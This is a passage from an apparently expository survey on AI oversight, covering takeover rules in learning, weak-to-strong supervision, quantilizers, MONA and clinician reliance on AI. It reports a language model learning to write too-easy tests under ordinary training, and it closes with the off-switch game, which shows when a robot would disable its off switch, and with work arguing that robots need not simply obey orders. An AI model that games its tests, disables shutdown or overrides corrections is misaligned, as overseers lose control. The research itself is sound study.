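*J*(pair) ≥ *J*(teacher) − *ε*/(1 − *γ*).

(The published versions include a further factor that tightens them when the teacher takes over often.)

The strict rule sets both an upper and a lower limit on the pair's performance. Raising its threshold makes the teacher take over more often and brings both limits closer to the teacher's own score. The tolerant rule sets only a lower limit. Whenever the learner acts, the pair loses at most *ε* compared with the teacher, so the total loss is at most *ε* + *γε* + *γ*²*ε* + … = *ε*/(1 − *γ*).

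This floor can be very low. In the driving experiments, *γ* was 0.99 and *ε* was 1.2, which puts the floor 120 points below the teacher's score. The bonus for reaching the destination was only 20 points. The case for the tolerant rule therefore depends mostly on how it performed in the experiments.

Xue and colleagues saved a driving program at three stages of its training and used the copies as strong, medium and weak teachers. The learners trained on 100 simulated road scenes and were tested on 50 new ones. With the tolerant rule, the learner scored about the same with all three teachers and did better than the imperfect ones. An earlier method, in which the teacher took over when the learner acted differently, did much worse with the medium and weak teachers, whose own scores seemed to limit the learner's. It also led to more crashes and lane departures during training.

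The two methods differed in other ways, but the strict rule also did badly when Xue and colleagues put it into their own method. It worked best on only one task, balancing a pendulum, which has a single control and where the right action is never far from the teacher's.

### What the tolerant rule still blocks

The tolerant rule works only where someone can score performance with a formula. A simulator can score speed, distance and arrival, but doctors and judges have no such formula for their work. If the formula is faulty, the rule will also allow any form of cheating that scores well.

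The takeover rule also blocks most truly new behavior. Ten networks estimate the value of the learner's actions, and when their estimates differ too much, the teacher takes over regardless of the average. These networks train only during a warm-up period in which the teacher drives, with some random variation in its steering. If the learner later meets a situation unlike anything in the warm-up, the estimates will probably differ too much, and they will keep differing however often the situation recurs. This is a reasonable precaution in a car, but it means the learner can try harmless new behavior only in situations close to those the teacher has already been in.

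The training adds to the problem by penalizing the learner for the step before each takeover. This teaches the learner to avoid situations in which the teacher steps in. That is useful when the takeover was right, but a wrong takeover teaches the learner to avoid a good action.

Another flaw is that the rule values the learner's action as if the teacher will drive from then on. Suppose the teacher's own choice has an expected value of 10, and the learner's action is worth 8 if the teacher continues from there but 15 if the learner does. With a margin of 1, the teacher takes over because 10 − 8 is more than 1, and the better plan is lost. This could happen with overtaking if the teacher would brake and drop back halfway through. The learner did get to overtake in the simulation, but the danger is greater for plans that bring a benefit only after many unfamiliar steps. Valuing the action as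 if the learner would continue is hard, because the learner keeps changing and starts out bad at the task.

### When people correct a robot

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied when human overseers, who don't compute expected rewards, step in. Eight people with experience of controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three object-handling tasks, and they could take control at any moment. The researchers graded the robot's and the human's actions using value estimates from a separate reference policy they had trained for each task.

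The robot's actions were about as good when people took over as when they didn't, but before takeovers the robot had stopped making progress. A model based on stalled progress predicted 61 percent of takeovers in data it had not seen, compared with 45 percent for a model based on bad actions. But fewer than one in five of the moments the stalled-progress model flagged were real takeovers, which leaves much of people's decision to take over unexplained.

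Stalled progress is a better reason for an overseer to intervene than strange behavior, because an overseer who waits for a stall will leave a novel strategy alone while it is visibly working. But this rule still works against any strategy that has to go through a period without progress before it starts to advance.

The corrections were often poor. Depending on the participant, 30 to 48 percent of them replaced the robot's action with one of no higher estimated value. Thirty percent of whole takeovers left the robot further from its goal than when they began.

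These figures probably overstate the number of wrong corrections because the estimates, like the tolerant rule, score a human's action as if the reference policy would finish the job. If the person was about to grasp an object from the left and the reference policy always grasps from the right, a sensible first move can score badly. The robot's final policy also tended to choose actions with higher estimated values than the human's. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute this mainly to different ways of solving the task, since people and robots both succeeded about 70 to 80 percent of the time.

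Their training method, Q-OIL, treats a correction as a hint about what to try. Whenever the human is in control, the action earns a small bonus on top of any reward from the task. The program keeps two estimates of how good an action is. One counts only the task's reward. The other, which steers the robot's learning, aims for

task reward + bonus + *γ* × (task-only estimate of what comes next).

Using the task-only estimate for the future keeps the bonus from raising the value of earlier actions. With a single estimate, the robot's mistakes just before a takeover would gain value because a bonus followed them, and the robot could learn to make them. When the researchers removed this separation, performance fell as the bonus grew. As the robot improves and people step in less, it learns mainly from the task's own reward. The method also trains the robot to imitate the corrections, but only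 lightly.

On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50 percent higher than that of the other methods, with almost 30 percent less human effort. A two-armed robot picked up a bottle and slid it into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts with Q-OIL, and in none with a method that gave corrections no bonus. In another task, pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the other method in three, a difference that could easily be chance. A single person supervised the three one-armed tasks, so it's unclear how much the results depend on the overseer.

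In simulation, Teegavarapu and colleagues also varied the quality of the corrections. When the corrections came from a policy that always succeeded, methods that copied them did about as well as Q-OIL. When they came from worse policies, Q-OIL did best. Copying is fine if the overseer is nearly perfect, but a learner that has to surpass its overseer needs a way to tell which corrections to ignore.

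### When a larger model corrects a smaller one

Developers train language-model agents in a similar way. In *on-policy distillation*, a small model, the learner, attempts a task, and training brings its word choices at each step of the attempt closer to those of a larger model, the teacher. In a task with many steps, one bad action can lead the learner into situations where the teacher's advice helps little. In 2026 several research groups therefore let the teacher replace some of the learner's actions before they took effect.

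In *Look Ahead Before You Distill*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of replacing one of a learner's actions with the teacher's. They took 1,000 failed runs from simulations of household chores, online shopping and school science. In each, they replaced the action at the point where learner and teacher disagreed most, then let the learner finish alone. This improved 31 percent of the runs, compared with 6 percent when they chose the point at random, so disagreement is a useful sign of error. But the teacher's action made the result worse in 19 percent of the 500 runs where they could measure a decline. All of these runs had originally failed, so a bad replacement could do less damage than in runs that were going well.

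Their training method tests each replacement by having the learner continue for a few steps after the teacher's action and, separately, after its own. It keeps the teacher's action only if the first continuation fits the teacher's preferences better. The check rejected about 60 percent of replacements at the learner's first step and more than 90 percent later in the task. Because the learner continues in both cases, the check avoids the tolerant rule's mistake of assuming that the teacher will continue. But it still depends on the teacher's preferences, so a good plan that the teacher would be unlikely to follow can lose the comparison.

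Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *UOPD*, prove exactly what takeovers are worth during a run. The expected gain is the sum, over all takeovers, of

(value of the teacher's action) − (value of the learner's action),

where both values assume that the learner plays on, without further help. In the earlier example, the learner's action was worth 15 with the learner continuing. If the teacher's action would be worth 12 with the learner continuing, taking over loses 3, even though the tolerant rule recommends it. The formula doesn't say how to find these values without trying both actions. Zhang and colleagues step in when the teacher gives the learner's action a low probability. In a test on household chores, one such correction raised the success rate from about 14 to 26 percent, and one at a random step raised it to 16 percent.

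Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation*, leave the decision partly to chance. If *s* measures how much the two models disagree about an action, the teacher takes over with probability

*s*/(1 + *s*).

That is 9 percent when *s* is 0.1, 50 percent when it is 1, and 90 percent when it is 9. Even a very unfamiliar action therefore sometimes takes effect, and the learner sees the result. In their tests, this worked better than a fixed threshold.

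Some of the learners did surpass their teachers. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Study and task | Teacher | Learner trained with takeovers | Learner trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, general-purpose teacher, shopping | 51.0 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| The same, household chores | 50.0 | 40.4 | 21.5 |
| Liu and colleagues, general-purpose teacher, school science | 26.1 | 27.5 | 17.1 |
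| Chen and colleagues, teacher trained for the task, shopping | 61.0 | 66.3 | 64.0 |
| The same, household chores | 79.9 | 74.1 | 67.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, teacher trained for the task, shopping | 77.9 | 69.3 | 66.9 |
| The same, new household chores | 92.8 | 88.8 | 85.3 |

Liu and colleagues' learner also beat its teacher on five of six types of household chore, although it had fewer than half as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). But the learners had practised these tasks and a general-purpose teacher had not, so beating it is less impressive than it sounds. Where the teacher had trained for the task, a learner surpassed it only once, and in that case the learner trained without takeovers surpassed it too. Takeovers usually helped the learners, but there is little evidence that they are what enables a learner to surpass a well-trained teacher.

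Too many takeovers did harm. Learners that depend on frequent help get less practice at the situations they will face alone. Zhang and colleagues got their best shopping results when the teacher replaced about 30 percent of actions at first and 5 percent by the end. When the share fell only from 50 to 30 percent, the learner completed 59.4 percent of the tasks, fewer than with no takeovers at all. *From Dissonance to Orchestration* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. A small model's accuracy peaked at 67.0 percent with no intervention, 68.5 percent with a moderate amount and 64.5 percent with twice as much. However, the heavily corrected model kept more of its peak accuracy as training went on.

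How much a correction helps may also depend on the learner's ability. In *TISD* (2026), the teacher replaced a single token (a word or part of a word) at a critical point in a model's answer. A model with 8 billion parameters then succeeded 9.9 percent of the time, compared with 1.7 percent when it kept its own token. The correction made no difference for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

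These teachers were mostly larger than their learners, but people who oversee very capable AI will be weaker than the learner. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to study this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, a GPT-4-level model trained this way by a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them.

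The gap runs from the weak model's score to the score the strong model would reach with correct labels. If those scores are 60 and 90 percent, a strong model that scores 84 after learning from the weak labels has recovered 80 percent of the gap. The strong model can do better than its labels because it has already learned much from reading text. The labels mostly show it which task to do, and applying what it knows is easier than reproducing the weak model's scattered mistakes.

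With enough training, though, a strong model can learn to copy the mistakes as well. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards it for sticking to its own view:

loss = (1 − *α*) × (mismatch with the weak label) + *α* × (mismatch with its own best guess).

Suppose the weak model gives "yes" a probability of 30 percent and the strong model gives it 80 percent. Ordinary training would pull the strong model towards 30 percent. The extra term rounds the strong model's own prediction up to 100 percent. If the term's weight, *α*, is 0.75, training pulls the model towards 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 100 = 82.5 percent, so it keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident. *α* starts at zero and rises early in training, so that the model can first learn the task from the weak model's labels.

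On language tasks with the widest gap between the two models, the term raised the typical share of that gap recovered from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, where plain training on weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the gap. The term can also make the strong model ignore a correction it needed, because it protects the model's confident answers whether they are right or wrong.

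Later work has tried to find out which weak labels deserve trust. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the weak model's internal activity whether each of its labels was correct. They then trained the strong model only on the labels most likely to be right. On general-knowledge questions, the weak model scored 52.6 percent. A much larger model from the same family scored:

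| Training of the large model | Score |
|---|---|
| No training on the task | 79.4% |
| Weak labels chosen at random | 86.0% |
| Weak labels chosen by the trust network | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 87.0% |

The large model was far better than its supervisor from the start, and randomly chosen weak labels produced most of the improvement. The trust network made more difference for some smaller students. It also worked in mathematics, where the weak model solved only about 4 percent of the problems. A student with 4 billion parameters rose from 10.9 to 22.0 percent with the trust network, compared with 19.6 percent when trained on unselected labels and 22.9 percent when trained on correct ones.

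The trust network has to learn from examples with known answers. These can come from easier or better-studied problems, but the network became less reliable when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It is therefore least reliable on new kinds of work, where an overseer most wants to know which of their corrections to trust. *DC-W2S* (2026) applies the same general idea, selecting reliable parts of noisy supervision, to reasoning in biology.

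Theorists have studied when a student can beat its supervisor. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), on how to choose weak supervisors, cites a 2025 proof by Medvedev and colleagues that this can happen even in random feature networks, a very simple kind of model. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model that the student needs a good start from earlier training. The student then improves until the weak supervisor's bias stops it. A verifier's consistent errors can hold a model back in a similar way.

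### Limiting novelty on purpose

All these methods try to allow more good new strategies. Other researchers have proposed giving some of them up, because the search that finds brilliant strategies also finds disastrous ones and ways to cheat.

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor described in *Quantilizers* (2016), starts from the range of actions a person might take, each with its usual probability. It ranks them by expected value and picks at random from the best fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. If *q* is 1 percent, it behaves like a person on the best of a hundred tries. No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was for the person, so

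expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the person.

If human-like actions cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* at 1 percent will cause one at most once in 10,000. This holds even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous, and even if the ranking is badly wrong.

The price is that it rarely does anything a person would almost never do. AlphaGo's move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a human player. Even if a quantilizer ranked such a move above all others, it could play it only this often:

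| Fraction *q* | Chance of playing the move | Limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 10 times a person's |
| 1% | 1% | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1,000 times |
| 0.01% | 100% | 10,000 times |

If *q* is 1 percent, the learner would play a more ordinary move 99 times in 100. It could still play better than most people, because it would consistently choose moves that people find only when they are playing well.

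The limit on harm weakens over a series of decisions. Suppose a disaster requires two unusual actions in a row, and a person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking each, or one in a million for both. A quantilizer with *q* at 1 percent could have up to a 10 percent chance of taking each action and a 1 percent chance of taking both, which is 10,000 times the human rate. Choosing among whole plans instead of single steps restores the original limit, but requires knowing how likely a person would be to follow each plan. The guarantee also depends on human-like behaviour being fairly safe.

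MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", restricts what the learner gets credit for. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *MONA* (2025). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for rewards that arrive many steps later, so a program can discover a sacrifice that wins a game, but it can also learn to set up a cheat. Under MONA, an action earns only its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval at the time. The overseer can think as far ahead as they like before approving, but what happens later doesn't change the credit.

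In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded it when the program passed, so it learned to write tests that were too easy. MONA rewarded the model's tests only for how good they looked to the overseer, so the model had nothing to gain from making them easy.

MONA doesn't reward strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. A strange but excellent move would get low approval and no credit for the win that followed. The learner could still surpass the overseer in tasks where recognising a good step is easier than thinking of one. For example, an editor may be able to tell that a sentence is right even if they couldn't have written it. MONA also doesn't stop every cheat, since an action that fools the overseer immediately still earns full credit.

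## Can people learn to let unfamiliar good actions pass?

Quantilizers and MONA prevent some actions that would surprise overseers, but they rule out good strategies along with dangerous ones. The other option is to help overseers judge surprising actions better.

Training can make overseers accept more of an AI's choices without improving their judgement. Suppose an AI is right 70 percent of the time, and an overseer who can't tell its right choices from its wrong ones accepts 70 out of 100. If a training course persuades the overseer to accept 90, but the overseer still can't tell them apart, wrong corrections fall from 21 to 7 and correct decisions rise from 58 to 66, but misses rise from 21 to 27. The course has then done more harm than good if a miss is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a wrong correction. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a study measuring only accuracy can't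 distinguish this kind of change from real improvement.

The course lowered both *f* and *d* in the veto formula from 30 to 10 percent, where *f* is the share of good actions the overseer rejects and *d* is the share of bad actions the overseer stops. A method that improves judgement lowers *f* without lowering *d*, or raises *d* without raising *f*.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

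AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the program for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers took positions where the program preferred one line of play to others, and searched for a simple list of weights, *v*, such that at every step

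*v* · *z*(chosen line) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected line).

Such a *v* measures something that AlphaZero's chosen lines have more of, and the researchers treated it as a concept. (They reversed the inequality to find things that AlphaZero avoids.)

Most concepts found this way were useless or already known, so the researchers filtered them:

1. They searched only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which favours ideas that the program learned late.
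2. They taught each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in such positions, and looked for improvement on positions it hadn't seen. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.
3. They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

In one of the resulting puzzles, most players would capture with a rook and press their attack on the exposed black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to recover, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

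Each grandmaster first tried puzzles for three or four concepts. They then saw how AlphaZero would have continued in the same positions, with no explanation or concept names, and finally tried new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
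| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The study had no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves.

The researchers selected the puzzles for ideas that were new to people, and never tested whether the grandmasters would now approve a strange blunder. A player who had learned only to pick the odd-looking move could score higher on this test but be a worse overseer. The results suggest that *f* can fall, but they don't show what happens to *d*. A fairer test would include positions where the strange move is bad. On the other hand, the grandmasters had to find AlphaZero's move, which is harder than approving it when someone else proposes it.

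### What changed in professional Go

Go professionals have had years to get used to superhuman programs. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Moves got lower grades the more they reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's choice. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose quickly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game.

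In the study, a move is novel if it is the first in its game to depart from every earlier game on record. The table gives the average quality of moves, in percentage points of winning chance, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Zero is the quality of moves that were not novel before the programs appeared.

| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |
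| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before 2016, professionals were right to distrust new moves, which were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards the gap was only 0.09 points, probably because players had got better at choosing which new moves to play. Unfamiliarity had therefore become a much weaker sign of error.

Players may also have got used to one style. *PGD* (2022), which describes a large collection of professional games, shows that players' opening moves matched an AI's preferred moves much more often after 2016. In online chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that the variety of openings fell as players gained experience with AI analysis. If people have merely memorised one program's preferred moves, the moves of a program with a different style will again look wrong to them.

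Memorisation can't explain all of the change in Go, though. About 60 percent of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and those moves improved too, as did their replies to opponents who had departed from KataGo's preferred sequence. When the researchers added 600,000 moves from AI games to the record, as if programs had played them before 2016, the rise in novelty barely changed.

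Watching AlphaGo play wasn't enough to produce the improvement. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. The players hardly improved in the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, when they could see only which moves it had made. They improved clearly after October 2017, when the open-source program Leela Zero appeared and they could analyse any position, see the predicted continuation and learn how much their own move had weakened their position. Professionals who were on military service without access to the programs did not improve.

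The researchers attribute the gains to seeing the AI's reasoning. But the new programs also let players practise as much as they liked and evaluated every move, so feedback may have helped as much as explanation. The gains were limited to about the first 50 moves. In the middle of the game, where positions are more complicated and less alike, the professionals remained as far behind the program as before.

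### Feedback on past overrides

Most overseers never get the feedback Go players now have, because nobody can tell them how the rejected action would have turned out. An organisation could supply some of it by having independent experts or a simulator grade past overrides, but it would also need to grade a sample of accepted actions. Overseers who heard only about their wrong corrections would learn to accept more, and those who heard only about bad actions they had let through would learn to step in more.

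The feedback would have to cover many cases. An overseer whose overrides are right exactly half the time would still see seven or more wrong ones in a batch of ten about 17 percent of the time, and might draw the wrong lesson. Pooling results across overseers would help, especially if they were grouped by type of case. A hospital could learn in months, for example, that its overrides of allergy warnings are usually right and its overrides of kidney warnings are usually wrong, which a single doctor might never notice.

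People may not learn even from clear results. In a study by Vinas and colleagues, physicians saw how every patient fared and still kept trusting an AI's false labels. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that education about AI didn't affect clinicians' trust, but telling them how well the system performed raised it. Higher trust could lead clinicians to make fewer wrong corrections, miss more of the AI's errors, or both.

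An overseer's sense of certainty is also poor feedback. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people decided whether two faces matched and then saw an AI's advice. They felt no surer when they rightly gave up a wrong answer than when they made a mistake, but they did feel surer when they rightly rejected bad advice.

### Cues that tell doctors when to trust an AI

Another approach is to give overseers a sign of how reliable each recommendation is. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw answers from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

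CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of the physicians rating a question saw support in at least one cited source, and 65.8 percent of the time otherwise. But apparent support made physicians accept both right and wrong answers more often. The table covers cases where either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| | Rejected CORA's right answer (*f*) | Kept their own right answer against CORA's wrong one (*d*) |
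|---|---|---|
| No source seemed to support CORA | 33 of 50 (66%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one source seemed to | 28 of 121 (23%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Wrong corrections became much rarer and missed errors much more common, as if the citations had mainly made physicians less willing to intervene. Some of that reluctance was sensible, because a supported answer was more likely to be right. However, the numbers are small, and support was not randomly assigned, so a physician who already leaned towards CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously.

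Chanda and colleagues' counts also imply that CORA alone was right 87.5 percent of the time, about five percentage points more than the physicians who used it. Most of the gap arose because physicians rejected 61 of the right answers in the table and resisted only 31 of the wrong ones.

Whether overseers should be encouraged to accept more of an AI's actions or fewer depends on how readily they already accept them. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists kept their own wrong answer over the AI's correct one in 1,245 of 1,384 cases, and kept their own right answer over the AI's wrong one in 487 of 569. Wrong corrections outnumbered useful ones, so a cue that made the dermatologists more accepting would probably have helped. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary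 Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the AI's incorrect recommendations, so the same cue could have made their decisions worse.

### Do explanations help?

Explanations might help overseers see why a strange recommendation is sound, or where it goes wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and scans. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats.

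| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 90% | 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% | 2.5 points | 88% | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91% | 30% |

(The last two columns cover right diagnoses with sound explanations and wrong diagnoses with faulty ones. For the list of five, the accuracy and both columns refer to its first diagnosis.)

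The list of five diagnoses did the most harm. Radiologists given it were far more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis but no more likely to follow a right one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop looking for a diagnosis that isn't on it.

The case for step-by-step reasoning is weaker than the 12-point gain suggests. In the table, radiologists who saw the reasoning followed right and wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Asking GPT-4 to reason also made its diagnoses more accurate, so those radiologists received better advice. Reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for the accuracy of the advice. It had no significant advantage in cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but those cases leave out many in which the AI's help mattered most. One possible benefit was that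 radiologists who saw the reasoning followed right diagnoses with faulty explanations 94 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for those who saw the short version. They made fewer wrong corrections, but this hardly suggests that they were checking the reasoning closely.

GPT-4 alone beat every group of radiologists. This is consistent with Schoeffer and colleagues' report that explanations have rarely helped people and AI together do better than the AI alone. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident but no more accurate than they were with the AI's prediction alone.

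Better oversight may also add little accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 percent of items. An overseer who overruled the AI on exactly those items would add 8.9 points to its accuracy, while simply combining the two sets of judgements added 0.4 points.

Explanations seem to work better when they give people something to check. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12 percent. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues gave people an AI fact-checking assistant. People relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, confidence and explanation, but their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results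 and evidence.

### Letting people make small changes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who identified algorithm aversion, later found a simple way to reduce it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they let some participants adjust a statistical model's forecasts. These participants were much more likely to use the model than those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and they forecast more accurately as a result. How much they could change the forecasts made little difference, so people seemed to want only a little control.

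A tight limit on changes also limits the damage from bad ones. Suppose the model's forecasts are off by 15 points on average and people's own forecasts by 20. If people can change each of the model's forecasts by at most 2 points, the average error can't exceed 17, however bad their judgement. But if the model is off by 40 points in an unusual case, an overseer who knows the right answer can only reduce the error to 38. Because the limit restricts good corrections as well as bad ones, it suits work where the model is usually more accurate than people and its worst errors are tolerable.

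Overseers can't make small adjustments to a yes-or-no decision, but they can sometimes test the action on a small scale first. For instance, a company could try an AI's strange pricing plan in two shops before using it in two hundred. The trial takes a little time, but it limits the damage if the plan is bad. It also produces evidence about whether the plan works, which a veto would prevent.

### Checking the result instead

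On some tasks, an overseer can ignore how strange an action looks because there is a reliable way to check the result. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that on October 6 OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about the limits of efficient computation. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

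The proof looked unlike earlier ones, so a mathematician who judged it by resemblance would have had good reason to suspect it. But according to Aaronson, OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean checks that every step follows from earlier steps or basic axioms by fixed rules, however unusual the argument is. Unlike a cue or a training course, such a check can reduce wrong corrections and missed errors at the same time.

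The proof checker Lean will reject a correct proof that leaves out steps, as nearly all proofs written for people do. Such a rejection means the proof needs more detail, and an AI can revise and resubmit it any number of times.

Lean certifies only the formal statement it is given. If a definition accidentally describes objects that can't exist, any claim about those objects is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. This is much easier than judging the proof, because the statement is far shorter and its ideas are familiar.

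Few tasks have a formal statement that captures everything people want. A school could use a program to confirm that an AI's odd-looking timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once. But the program wouldn't detect that a pupil in a wheelchair has a class on the third floor unless someone had included that in the rules.

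## Should an AI accept a correction it believes is wrong?

When nobody can check the result as Lean checks a proof, an AI and its overseer may still disagree after each has explained its reasons, and one of them has to give way. If the AI is usually right in such disputes, deferring to the overseer will usually mean acting on the wrong answer. Whether the AI should defer anyway depends largely on how sure people can be of its goals.

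### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a robot that is considering an action and a human who can switch it off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure how good the action would be. It can act at once, disabling the off switch if necessary; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

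Suppose the robot gives the action a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the human knows which it is and always chooses correctly, waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the human would press the off switch only if the action was bad. The robot therefore has no reason to disable the switch.

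If the human never makes mistakes, waiting for their decision is never worse than acting, however confident the robot is. But the robot has to treat that decision as information. If it treated the off switch as a random hazard, like lightning, it would never have a positive reason to wait.

Human error changes the result. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth

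0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*,

which is more than 2 only if *e* is below 40 percent. That is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot should wait only for a human who errs less often than it does. A robot that is 99 percent sure should wait only for a human who is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. This is the value of a standing veto again, worked out by the AI instead of the organisation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

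They also consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and who allows an action worth *U* with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)),

where a larger *β* means more mistakes. If *β* is 5, this human allows an action worth 10 about 88 percent of the time and one worth 1 only 55 percent of the time. If the robot's estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², it gains this much by waiting instead of taking its next best option:

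*σ*² × (human's responsiveness) − |*μ*| × (chance of a correction).

Responsiveness is how much the chance of approval rises, on average, when the action is worth one unit more. In a correction, the human does the opposite of what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections aren't random, and the second is what it would lose if they were.

As the robot learns what the human wants, *σ* shrinks and the robot gains less by waiting. If *μ* is 10, waiting gains 0.83 when *σ* is 10 but only 0.04 when *σ* is 5, even with a human who never errs. Very few human mistakes would then be enough to make acting alone the better choice.

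Designers could deliberately keep the robot unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much doubt makes the robot more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also note that the robot in the game can learn about the action's value only from the human's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to and then decide for itself.

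### Learning from orders instead of obeying them

A robot that has watched someone long enough may know what they want better than their latest order shows. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that receive an order at every step. One always obeys, while the other uses all the orders so far to estimate what the human cares about, then does whatever is best by that estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that the best version of the second robot always does at least as well as the obedient one, and does better unless the human always gives the best possible order.

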